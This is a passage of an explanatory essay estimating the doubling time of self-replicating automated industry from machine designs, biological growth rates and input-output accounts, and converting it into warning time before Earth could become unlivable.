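# How fast self-replicating industry could double, and how much warning people would have before Earth became unlivable

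## The question and the arithmetic of doubling

Self-replicating industry is a set of machines, factories and power plants that together can make more of themselves without human labour. No such industry exists yet. Even a highly automated factory depends on people somewhere in its supply chain to mine, drive, install or repair. Several researchers who study the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) think that dependence could end once AI systems and robots can do the mental and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production that might follow.

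Industry takes up land, uses materials and gives off heat, and Earth's surface area is fixed. If automated industry spread over the planet without anyone intending harm, would people have years between noticing the spread and being unable to live on Earth, or only weeks? Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which solar panels earn more than crops, region after region gives up farming, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of agriculture. The story includes no growth rate, so its "few years" is a narrative choice, not a result.

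Planetary conversion means turning Earth's land, materials and energy flows over to industry. The notice point is the level of expansion at which people would plainly see industry taking land or resources. Anyone doing the calculation has to choose that level and state it. The unlivable point is the level at which most people could no longer get food, water or survivable temperatures. Warning time is how long industry would take to grow from the notice point to the unlivable point.

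### Why labour limits growth today

A factory owner who doubles the machines on the floor without hiring anyone mostly gets idle machines. Machines and workers complement each other, as MacAskill and Moorhouse put it, so an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, attributes today's slow growth to this shortage, because "you cannot manufacture new workers". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) The present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff the extra plants.

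Unlike human workers, robots and the computer chips that run them can be manufactured. If they can do people's work, labour becomes another manufactured input, and output can go back into building capacity until materials, energy or space run out. No single robot has to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes an array of factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, which replicates only as a whole.

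Growth can speed up before automation is complete. Binder considers an economy in which humans must still do one task in 20. Workers displaced from the other 19 can move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people. If the last task still couldn't be automated by then, the supply of workers would limit growth again.

### Closure

Engineers met another form of this problem in the summer of 1980, when a team working for NASA drew up plans for a lunar factory that would make copies of itself from Moon soil. The plans appear in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The team worried most about closure, which is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can make for itself. A system needs three kinds of closure: matter closure (it can handle and shape every material it consists of),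 energy closure (it can generate enough power, in the right form) and information closure (it can direct all the work). The designer then asks, for each item on the parts list, whether the system can make it at all, make enough of it and make it fast enough.

Each new part calls for a machine, and each machine has parts of its own, so the list could grow without end. According to NASA, whether it does depends on how many new parts, not yet on the list, are needed on average to make each part. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever and closure is impossible. If it is less than one, the list converges. With an average of one half, for example, 1,000 starting parts require 500 more, those require 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. Earth's industry already meets this condition with humans at the controls, since existing machines make every existing kind of machine. NASA even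 described an industrial nation as a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. In 1982, nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Partial closure is much easier than full closure. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, with the rest imported from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. For raw materials, NASA estimated that a lunar factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements in the NASA team's model of US industry.

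The missing few percent affect growth rates out of proportion to their mass. A system with 95% closure still needs the other 5% from outside, and those deliveries have to double each time the system does. If they stay flat, growth stops being exponential once stocks run out. Human labour is the largest such gap in the present economy, so automating it would change the growth rate much more than a better machine tool would.

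### The formulas

Something that grows at a constant continuous rate *g* has, after a time *t*, multiplied by *e* to the power *gt*. Setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time, and the rest follows from counting doublings:

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate ≈ 0.69 / growth rate

number of doublings = log₂ (end level / start level)

warning time = number of doublings × doubling time

The rate in the first line is continuous, so it differs from the annual percentage growth that newspapers report. A continuous rate of 0.69 per year means 100% growth over the year, or one doubling. An economy that grows by 3% a year has a continuous rate of just under 0.03 and doubles in about 23 years.

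An industry that covers 1% of an area and keeps doubling will cover 2%, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, and will fill the area partway through the next doubling. Filling it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64, doublings. The last full doubling takes the cover from 50% to 100%, so when three-quarters of the area is still free, only two doublings remain. If the industry doubles once a year, it fills the area in about six years and eight months. If it doubles every ten days, it takes about 66 days.

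The warning time is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the level at which people notice the industry or the level at which Earth becomes unlivable. Noticing the industry at 0.1% of the area instead of 1% adds only 3.3 doublings, which makes the warning about 50% longer. Misjudging the unlivable point by a factor of two changes the warning by one doubling. But a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the estimated warning ten times too long or too short, so most of the work has to go into estimating the doubling time.

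These calculations assume a constant rate, but there are reasons to think it could rise or fall. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make as more of them exist, and guesses that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. When the rate varies, the total time is the sum of the lengths of the individual doublings. Suppose the rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the remaining 0.64 of a doubling takes about two months. The 6.64 doublings therefore take about four years and eight months, instead of six years and eight months at a constant rate.

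Geometry could slow growth. Two members of the NASA team pointed out that if square or hexagonal factory units pack a flat surface, and each can build a copy only on a free side, the units in the middle are soon surrounded. Growth is then exponential for only about as many generations as a unit has sides. After that, the number of units grows with the square of time as the edge moves outward. NASA did not think this decisive, because transport links can carry materials and finished parts through the built-up area to wherever there is room. Still, the land occupied doubles as fast as the machines only if new sites remain within reach and each unit of industry keeps taking up the same amount of ground.

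### From a doubling time to a warning time

Anyone who wants to put other numbers into the calculation can follow the same five steps:

1. Estimate the doubling time of a self-replicating industry.
2. Add the build-up from today's economy, which contains few of the robots and automated plants that such an industry would start from.
3. Find the unlivable point, in the same units as the notice point.
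4. Count the doublings between the two points and convert them into time.
5. Ask whether growth would really run that far, and at that speed.

There are several independent ways to do the first step. One can look at designs for self-copying machines, or at how fast living things multiply. One can also use an input-output table, a government record of what every industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment each industry holds, to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

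A narrower route goes through energy payback time, which is how long a power source must run to return the energy spent on building it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series of posts on these estimates, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. It pays back in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than a tenth per day, whatever else it has in abundance, and by the first formula its doubling time cannot be less than 6.9 days. (The figure is below ten because panels finished early start contributing to the next ones straight away.)

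Both routes have to allow for construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first output. This lag hardly matters at 3% growth, but in an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that spend two years in an unfinished factory sit idle for more than two doublings.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests all its own output and also receives a share of the ordinary economy's output each year. More outside investment makes the sector larger at every date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Outside investment can therefore bring the notice point forward, but once the sector is growing mainly by reinvesting its own output, the time from then to the unlivable point depends on how fast the machines can copy themselves.

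### Common mistakes

The Von Neumann rate is a maximum rather than a forecast, because it describes an economy in which nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. In a toy case from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double in two years if they built only more factories, but if a quarter of them make other goods, the doubling time rises to about two and a half years. The gap is wider in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, where the doubling time is 1.2 years when everything goes back into production and about 2.2 years under one assumption about how much people would consume. The energy payback bound that Binder derives for solar power, ten days to a month, is an even weaker kind of limit because it concerns energy supply alone, and robots or chips might well take longer to multiply. Vasco Grilo, who recommends Binder's work, rightly notes in *How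 Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Another mistake is to confuse money with physical output. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods at their prices, and rapid automation would change those prices drastically. Imagine an economy that makes 10 solar panels at \$100 each and sells \$1,000 worth of haircuts. Years later it makes 1,000 panels at \$1 each and sells the same haircuts. At each year's prices, its output is worth \$2,000 both times. Its output has grown about 50-fold at the old prices and about doubled at the new ones. Whichever prices are used, the panels cover 100 times as much land. The economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, that "real GDP is not a quantity". MacAskill and Moorhouse point to farming, which employed much of the American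 workforce in 1900 and now makes up less than 1% of the country's GDP, because farms became so productive.

So a GDP forecast, whether of modest or enormous growth, does not establish whether industry will physically expand fast. Estimating warning time requires measuring that expansion in square kilometres, tonnes or watts, but input-output tables record dollars. Binder treats the dollars as stand-ins for the steel and electricity they bought in 2017, which is reasonable for estimating a growth rate, but warns against taking each sector's dollar share of a future economy literally.

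The last mistake is to count the warning from today instead of from the notice point. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, human energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing from there to 100% would take 13.3 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year. But if people noticed only when industry was using 1% of the sunlight, half of those doublings would already have happened, leaving less than seven years of warning. A government that watched production statistics closely might see the expansion sooner, so an estimate could state a lower notice point and count the warning from there.

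## Estimates from self-replicating machine designs and living things

An engineer can estimate how fast a self-copying factory would multiply without building one. A copy has a certain mass, each kilogram of it takes a certain amount of raw material, and the factory can process raw material only so fast:

replication time = mass of the copy × raw material per kilogram of product ÷ raw material processed per year

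Closure affects copying time through the middle term, called the extraction ratio. A factory that has to find more rare elements for itself has a higher ratio and takes longer to copy itself. The formula covers only the supply of materials. Machines must also shape the parts and assemble them, and the slowest stage limits how fast the factory can copy itself.

### The lunar factory

NASA's 1980 team designed a lunar "seed" factory of 100 tonnes that would make another 100 tonnes of its own components each year. Robots would strip-mine the soil around a platform 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the team's report (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), assumes that each tonne of product requires 40 tonnes of soil. The factory would therefore process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, or 0.13 kilograms per second. Earlier designs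 for chemical plants in space needed 140 to 600 tonnes of equipment to process one kilogram per second, so by the same ratio the lunar chemical plant would weigh 18 to 78 tonnes. The low figure fits easily into a 100-tonne factory, but the high one leaves only 22 tonnes for everything else, including an electronics plant that the team estimated at 7 tonnes.

The team assumed the one-year replication time in this calculation rather than deriving it. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported on the team's work, write that the team "selected" a year as a trial value. It chose 100 tonnes in much the same way, partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers "only crude estimates".

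The copying time can be calculated from these figures instead of being set at a year. If half the factory's mass is chemical plant, then with the same extraction ratio and range of plant designs, it would process enough soil for a copy in between 4 and 18 months. The factory's total mass doesn't affect this time, since a factory twice as big has twice the plant and twice as much to copy. So the design supports "about a year" as far as materials go, to within about a factor of two either way.

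The estimates for the other stages have less support. A second appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes an average part of 0.1 kilograms, which makes a million parts. A casting robot would have to make a mould every 30 seconds, all year. This would be easier than it sounds because most parts would have a ready pattern, and there would be fewer parts if they were as heavy as the average car part, which weighs about five times as much. The team had no parts list and estimated that compiling one would take tens of thousands of hours of work. They argued instead that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make every common class of part. The estimate for the electronics plant, 7 tonnes, has even less support because it comes from a personal communication.

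The design also had little power or hydrogen to spare. Estimates of the chemical plant's power needs ran from 455 kilowatts to 10.9 megawatts, while the seed would have generated about 2 megawatts. The team thought the lower estimates more appropriate because its process used low-temperature acids instead of great heat. Processing 4,000 tonnes of lunar soil would yield about 200 kilograms of hydrogen, and the planned chemicals needed all of it, with 5% set aside for losses. One bad leak could have stopped the factory from copying itself. Hydrogen is plentiful on Earth, so a factory here would not face that shortage.

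Even if the replication time is exactly a year, the doubling time may be shorter. It is a year if every factory works alone on its own copy. If they all work together on one copy at a time, each new factory starts helping as soon as it is finished. The first copy takes a year, the second six months, the third four months, and *N* copies take

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years.

This sum grows like the natural logarithm of *N*, so the doubling time settles at 0.69 years, just over eight months. Freitas and Zachary calculated that output could then reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years, compared with at most 100,000 tonnes if each factory worked alone. After 18 years of the faster growth, they estimated output at more than 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time.

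### Other designs

Robert Freitas, a member of the NASA team, had already designed a self-copying interstellar probe. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, give it a mass of 443 tonnes and a replication time of 53.7 years. The NASA appendix gives 500 years for the same design, so the time is uncertain, but both figures are much slower than the lunar factory's. The difference is due to closure, which required the probe to extract 84 elements from asteroids. It would have had to process 26,800 kilograms of rock per kilogram of product, 670 times the lunar factory's ratio. Several lunar plant designs from the 1970s had ratios between 1.1 and 1.7 because they extracted only about six abundant elements, but the NASA team did not expect them to reach more than 60 to 90% closure.

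In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of self-replicating robots, called auxons, in the desert. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, describes "suitcase-size robots" moving among solar panels across hundreds of miles of New Mexico. Some would scrape up an inch of dirt and carry it to electric ovens, which would extract metals and silicon, and others would shape and assemble the parts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would measure 10 to 30 centimetres, run on a grid of ceramic track and double in number every three to six months. They could double this fast largely because the colony would use only the ten most common elements in desert soil, and so would process little more material than it used. But Lackner and Wendt did not say what the auxons or the plant that makes their chips would be made of, or show that ten elements would be enough. The ovens would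 also run at up to 2,300 °C with hydrogen inside and oxygen in the surrounding air, and Lackner and Wendt admitted that leaks were likely.

The physicist Freeman Dyson had inspired them with a thought experiment about a rock-eating machine that multiplies across the deserts of the American West. As NASA retells it, Congress allows the machine to spread on condition that each unit keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned. The manufacturer then sells an "egg" guaranteed to mature within a few years into a complete set of basic industries, provided the buyer keeps people out of the construction area while it grows.

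*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) does not aim for full closure. Its factory makes almost all its own parts, and people operate it on site or remotely from Earth. The paper gives a doubling time of under a year as the requirement for a colony to become large within two decades, so this figure is also a target. Because the crew has to grow along with the factory, the design would also run into the shortage of workers that limits growth today, unless AI took over the controls.

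| Design | Mass | Replication or doubling time | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory (1980) | 100 tonnes | 1 year, chosen as a target | Full; plausible for materials, not shown for parts |
| Interstellar probe (1980) | 443 tonnes | 53.7 years, or 500 | Full, with 84 elements |
| Desert auxons (1995) | About 20 kilograms | 3 to 6 months | Full, with 10 elements; not shown |
| Guided factory (2021) | Not fixed | Under 1 year, as a target | Almost all parts; people operate it |

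Nobody has built any of these designs. After a change of administration in 1981, NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the lunar plan, according to Freitas and Merkle. The team had proposed to start with a computer and robot arms that would assemble another computer and more arms from ready-made modules. Later stages would have used smaller and smaller parts, until the arms were building the machines that make the parts.

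### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

Smaller machines should be able to copy themselves faster. A robot arm ten centimetres long can move its tip about as fast as an arm a metre long, but it has a tenth of the distance to cover, so it finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. If everything in a factory shrinks in proportion, including the parts it makes, replication time should fall in proportion to length. Since mass is proportional to the cube of length, replication time should be proportional to the cube root of mass, so a machine with a thousandth of the mass would copy itself ten times as fast.

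A machine shop contains the lathes, mills and other tools needed to make more lathes and mills. As a very rough estimate, one machinist could build the contents of another shop in a year. A robot working around the clock would put in about four times as many hours. If it were clumsier and took twice as long over each job, it could copy the shop in six months. Shrinking everything to a fifth of its linear size would reduce the shop from 125 cubic metres and 6,250 kilograms to one cubic metre and 50 kilograms, and would cut the copying time to about five weeks.

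Only the last factor of five comes from size. The estimate also leaves out much of the manufacturing, because the small shop receives its steel as castings, rods and plates, and its electronics ready-made. The electronics are a tiny share of the machine's weight but probably require the most industry to make, so the five-week estimate covers metalworking, not industry as a whole.

Some processes do not speed up when they shrink. Chemical reactions take as long in a small vessel as in a large one, and the plaster in NASA's moulds needed six to eight minutes to set, whatever the size of the casting. Other equipment works less well when it is small. An oven five times smaller cools about 25 times as fast, because the time heat takes to travel is proportional to the square of the distance, so it needs much more power for each kilogram inside it. This heat loss sets a minimum size for a steel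 furnace, perhaps a cubic metre of molten metal, which is enough for a hundred of the miniature shops. Small machines also need electric motors that are larger in proportion to their size. A miniature industry would therefore still include some large, slow plants, and once the small machines were fast enough, those plants would set the doubling time.

Small machines also lose some of their advantage when crowded. Each has a lot of surface for its mass, through which it can shed heat and take in material, but when millions lie in a heap, only the outside of the heap is exposed.

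Freitas and Merkle tested the size argument against data. They plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, over a range of nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. The trend line is

replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^¼

The exponent is a quarter instead of a third because animals and plants distribute food and energy through branching networks, which scale differently from solid machinery. The formula gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and ten years for a 100-tonne factory, which is ten times NASA's figure. Freitas and Merkle describe the factory as close to the line. A factor of ten looks small on a chart that spans so many powers of ten, but for a warning time it is the difference between one year and ten. The NASA team also chose its one-year figure in advance, so that point on the chart is not evidence that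 machines follow the trend. Freitas and Merkle say that whether biological scaling applies to machines "remains to be fully investigated".

They also thought that large replicators would never be profitable. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, which would take ordinary machinery between 2 and 20 years. The owner would have to pay skilled operators throughout and would end up with a nearly obsolete factory. AI that ran the machines would remove the cost of the operators, but the expansion would still take years.

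### Building with atoms

The size argument leads naturally to atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would build things by placing individual atoms or molecules. Freitas and Merkle consider replicators that copy themselves in around 1,000 seconds. At that speed, 20 doublings would take less than six hours. (They give about two and a half days, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 seconds per doubling.)

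Shrinking an ordinary robot would not achieve this. Freitas and Merkle describe Freitas's conjecture that a replicator works best when the parts it receives are about as large as the parts it is made of. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts wastes time if it first has to assemble them from micron-sized ones. A machine that starts from loose atoms should therefore have atom-sized parts. But the first machine that can place atoms would probably be a large instrument, something like a modified scanning probe microscope, that has to move a heavy mechanism for every tiny component. It would be very slow, and somebody would have to use it to build the first small, fast machine.

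The assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed would replicate at least a thousand times more slowly than organisms of its size, but at least ten times faster than ordinary industrial machinery. They think better designs could overtake biology, though these would use more power per unit of volume. Energy supply also limits nanotechnology, as the section on solar farms discusses. Doubling in days through atomically precise manufacturing depends on a technology that exists only in theory, so it is a separate scenario and should not be averaged with the estimates for factories.

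### What living things show

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate how fast robots might eventually multiply. They set aside bacteria, which can double in hours, as perhaps too simple to build complex machines, and look for the fastest-multiplying animals with brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, doubling in little more than a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable guess for the shortest time in which robots could eventually double.

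This is an estimate of a limit, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to start far more slowly, with a doubling time of around a year. Whether robots would get that fast before Earth was full depends on how quickly their growth speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had ever made by 2025. Growing a billionfold takes 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every five of those, the doubling time halves six times and ends at about six days. If the growth rate doubles after every one, the doubling time ends at a few hundredths of a second, which is absurd. The calculation shows that fast doublings could arrive before Earth was full, but also that a learning curve can't be trusted over a billionfold increase. The note acknowledges that factories and other equipment may improve more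 slowly than the robots and limit their growth.

Critics of the comparison point out that flies and rats eat food that already contains sugars, fats and amino acids, so they only have to rearrange materials that other organisms have made. For a machine, this would be like finding finished components lying on the ground. Making a kilogram of machinery from rock takes roughly 100 megajoules, and industrial equipment uses between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram of its own mass. This gives a replication time of between four months and three years, about the same range as the designs. An animal might need only 1 megajoule to turn food into a kilogram of body, which would take between one and twelve days with the same power per kilogram. On these rough numbers, most of the gap between flies and factories comes from their starting materials, and very little comes from flies being better designed.

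Fast replication does not require food that something else has made. Plants and algae live on sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, yet some single-celled algae double within hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in about one and a third to four and a half days. Replication is easier for algae and duckweed than for industry, though, because their raw materials arrive as gas or in solution, already separated and ready to absorb, and almost every cell of a duckweed plant collects light or nutrients. A tree, which has to build a trunk, grows far more slowly. Industry takes its metals and silicon from solid minerals, and breaking those down uses much of its energy.

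Organisms that multiply quickly cannot necessarily do industrial work. No organism transmits electricity over long distances, and none can run a furnace, because every cell contains its whole manufacturing system, including proteins and DNA that break down at high temperatures. Davidson and Hadshar concede that fruit flies are weak and that nobody can program one like a computer. They suggest that small replicators might multiply first and then switch to building larger and more complex machines, prompted by something like instinct or by instructions from an AI.

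That could work, but a fly's doubling time would then describe only the first phase. We couldn't use it to estimate how long the second phase, which would have to produce the larger machines, would take. Among living things, bigger and more capable species generally take longer to reproduce. A caterpillar's change into a butterfly is no precedent for the second phase either, because it transforms one animal rather than combining millions into a single machine.

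However, a replicator might not have to do any industrial work to make Earth unlivable. It could do so by spreading and consuming living matter. Freitas has estimated how long nanomachines would take to do this, and the section that calculates warning times includes his result. The food objection is also weaker for such machines, because they would have plenty of ready-made material until the biosphere ran out.

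### Checking what crosses the boundary

Self-replication estimates usually go wrong by omitting something the machine needs from outside. Drawing a boundary around the machine and listing everything that has to cross it exposes these omissions. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication, and the fastest examples tend to avoid this requirement by relying on outside inputs.

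The company Zyvex, for instance, designed microscopic robot arms that would assemble more arms, so that one became two, two became four, and so on. Freitas and Merkle explain that a chip-making process would produce the parts in exactly the right places, and that power and computer control would come from outside. Growth would stop when the arms covered the surface or the parts ran out. Similarly, a small LEGO robot that researchers have built copies itself far faster than its mass would predict because it doesn't have to make its own bricks. Both doubling times cover only assembly, not the time needed to make the parts.

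Imported "vitamin" parts are harder to spot because they weigh so little. If the lunar factory had 95% closure, its first copy would need 5 tonnes of supplies from Earth, but the tenth doubling would need 2,560 tonnes, or the payload of about a hundred Apollo missions. Transport would be much easier on Earth, but if the plants that make the vitamin parts double more slowly than the rest, the estimate should use their doubling time.

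For the first step of the procedure, the designs support a doubling time of between several months and a few years. Eight months to a year is a reasonable central estimate if machines work about as well as the NASA team hoped. Three to six months is optimistic, because it assumes the auxons' ten elements are enough. The agreement between the designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Freitas contributed to the probe, the lunar factory and the chart that compares them, and two of the times in the table are targets. Doubling times of days or weeks should be treated as a separate case that specifies which technology would make them possible and what the machines would consume.

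## Estimates from the accounts of a whole industrial economy

The copying times of the lunar factory and the desert auxons depend on guesses about machines that no one has built. Input-output tables and the equipment records that accompany them describe existing industries, including those that make the ball bearings and chips that most designers of self-copying factories expected to import.

Statisticians compile an input-output table by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. The column for aluminium smelting, for instance, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. An economy without workers would differ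 from today's far more than the 1950 economy differed from the 1945 one, so his success is only modest evidence for the calculations below.

### An economy with two industries

The Von Neumann growth rate is easiest to see in an economy that makes only machines and energy. Each machine either builds machines or generates energy. A builder finishes one machine a year and uses 2 units of energy. A generator supplies 4 units a year, so it can power two builders.

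Suppose there are 150 machines. The best split is 100 builders and 50 generators, which leaves nothing idle. The builders finish 100 machines a year. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 15 of the new ones replace worn-out machines and the other 85 add to the total. The growth rate is 85/150, or 0.57 a year, and the doubling time is about 15 months.

Any other split gives slower growth. With 120 builders and 30 generators, half the builders have no power, and the growth rate falls to 0.30. With 75 of each, half the energy goes to waste, and the rate is 0.40.

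Two equations, one for each good, give the same answer. An economy that makes *m* machines and *e* units of energy a year needs *m* builders and *e*/4 generators. Its new machines must replace a tenth of that stock and also expand it at the growth rate *g*, while its energy must cover what the builders use:

*m* = (0.1 + *g*) × (*m* + *e*/4)

*e* = 2*m*

Substituting *e* = 2*m* gives *m* = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.5*m*, so *g* = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57. Neither the size of the economy nor the price of energy affects the result. A table in dollars can therefore yield a physical growth rate, as long as a dollar's worth of each product always represents the same amount of that product.

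For hundreds of industries, the equations combine into one:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. The matrix *A* contains the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, *K* the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output, and *D* the yearly replacements for whatever wears out. The equation has no term for consumption because all output goes back into production. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate balances the equation with every industry's output above zero. This is the Von Neumann rate, and the corresponding *x* gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

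### The calculation for the United States

Binder solved this equation for the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, using the 2017 tables reduced to 398 industries. He added the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private industry relies on, which raised total capital from about \$27 trillion to \$34 trillion. If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year.

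Binder then added two industries that supply robots and computers, to account for their cost. A robot body costs \$30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost without a break. Its control software runs in a data centre, where one server replaces about 130 workers and costs \$425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. The figure of 130 workers assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate. Carlsmith gave a plausible range that spans four powers of ten, so Binder repeated the calculation with robots and computing at ten times the cost.

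The doubling times, in months, depend on those costs and on how many hours the equipment runs:

| Running hours | Free labour | \$30,000 robots, computing priced in | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 10 | 10–11 | 18 |
| Every hour of the year | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Binder's main case is the middle column of the row where machines run around the clock. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in ten to eleven months. He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between that row and the last one, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still have to cool down and tools would wear out. The most pessimistic combination, costly robots at today's running hours, gives a doubling time of just over two years.

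In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot makers and data centres together account for only about 2% of output. Construction and machinery account for more than a third, and machinery's share is 16 times what it is now. Binder's own table shows that if industry runs around the clock, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18, which would make a warning time about 70% longer. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion of his later article for general readers, that such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly.

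Tables for other rich countries give similar results. Binder ran a coarser version, with 45 industries, for 18 of these countries and concluded that industry in a typical one would grow at close to 0.6 a year with free labour. He found no reliable figures for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there, since its industry uses more labour.

A more important weakness of the American data is that statistics on capital cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the calculation assigns every industry in a group the same amount of equipment per dollar of output. Even the detailed tables would not show a shortage of one specialised machine inside a large industry. The calculation shows that the economy as a whole has the capacity to copy itself in a year, but it doesn't rule out that some small, slow supplier would delay the whole process.

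### Construction lags

Construction lag lowers all these rates. Whatever enters service today consists of materials that the economy set aside earlier, when it was smaller. If every investment takes a time *L* to start producing, then

growth rate = growth rate without lags × *e*^(−growth rate × *L*)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so a lag slows a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one. With a lag of six months, an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.5 a year grows at 0.41, and its doubling time lengthens from 17 months to 20. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2 a year grows at 1.13, and its doubling time lengthens from about four months to more than seven.

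This makes very short doubling times hard to reach with ordinary construction. To double every month despite a six-month lag, equipment would have to produce more than 500 times its own value each year. Industry could double in weeks only if its factories took weeks or less to build.

Most factories today take one to two years to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could cut the usual time to three to six months. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because some materials arrive on the first day and others just before the plant opens. In his main case, an effective lag of one year for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.49.

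### Ores and oil

A growing economy also has to mine poorer ores. When ore contains half as much metal, miners have to crush twice as much rock to get the same amount, which takes about twice the equipment. Among the common metals, this problem is most serious for copper. Copper miners worked ore with about 2% metal in 1900, compared with about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would take about as much copper as people have extracted so far.

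Binder estimates that once the economy reached ten times its present size, copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are plentiful. Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the annual growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

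His estimates for metals only go up to an economy ten times the size of today's, which would take a little more than three doublings. Growing from today's energy production to 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would take more than six doublings. By then industry might have to extract its scarcer metals from common rock, as the lunar factory would have done, and nobody has calculated a Von Neumann rate for an economy that does this.

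Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building the equipment for an economy twice the present size would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and an economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

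Growth slows when energy takes more equipment to produce, because more of the machines have to produce energy instead of building machines. In the two-industry economy, if each generator supplied only half as much energy, the best split would be 75 builders and 75 generators, and growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.40. In Binder's model, if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much equipment, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries would grow even more slowly, as the next section explains.

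When Binder assumes that all mining needs twice as much equipment, and adds lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, the growth rate is 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 14 months. Running every hour of the year shortens the doubling time to nine months.

People would also consume some of the output. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of what it makes. That is twice the figure of about ten months for full reinvestment, so the estimate leaves out lags and depletion. Including both raises the doubling time to a little over two years.

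### Why older methods copy themselves faster

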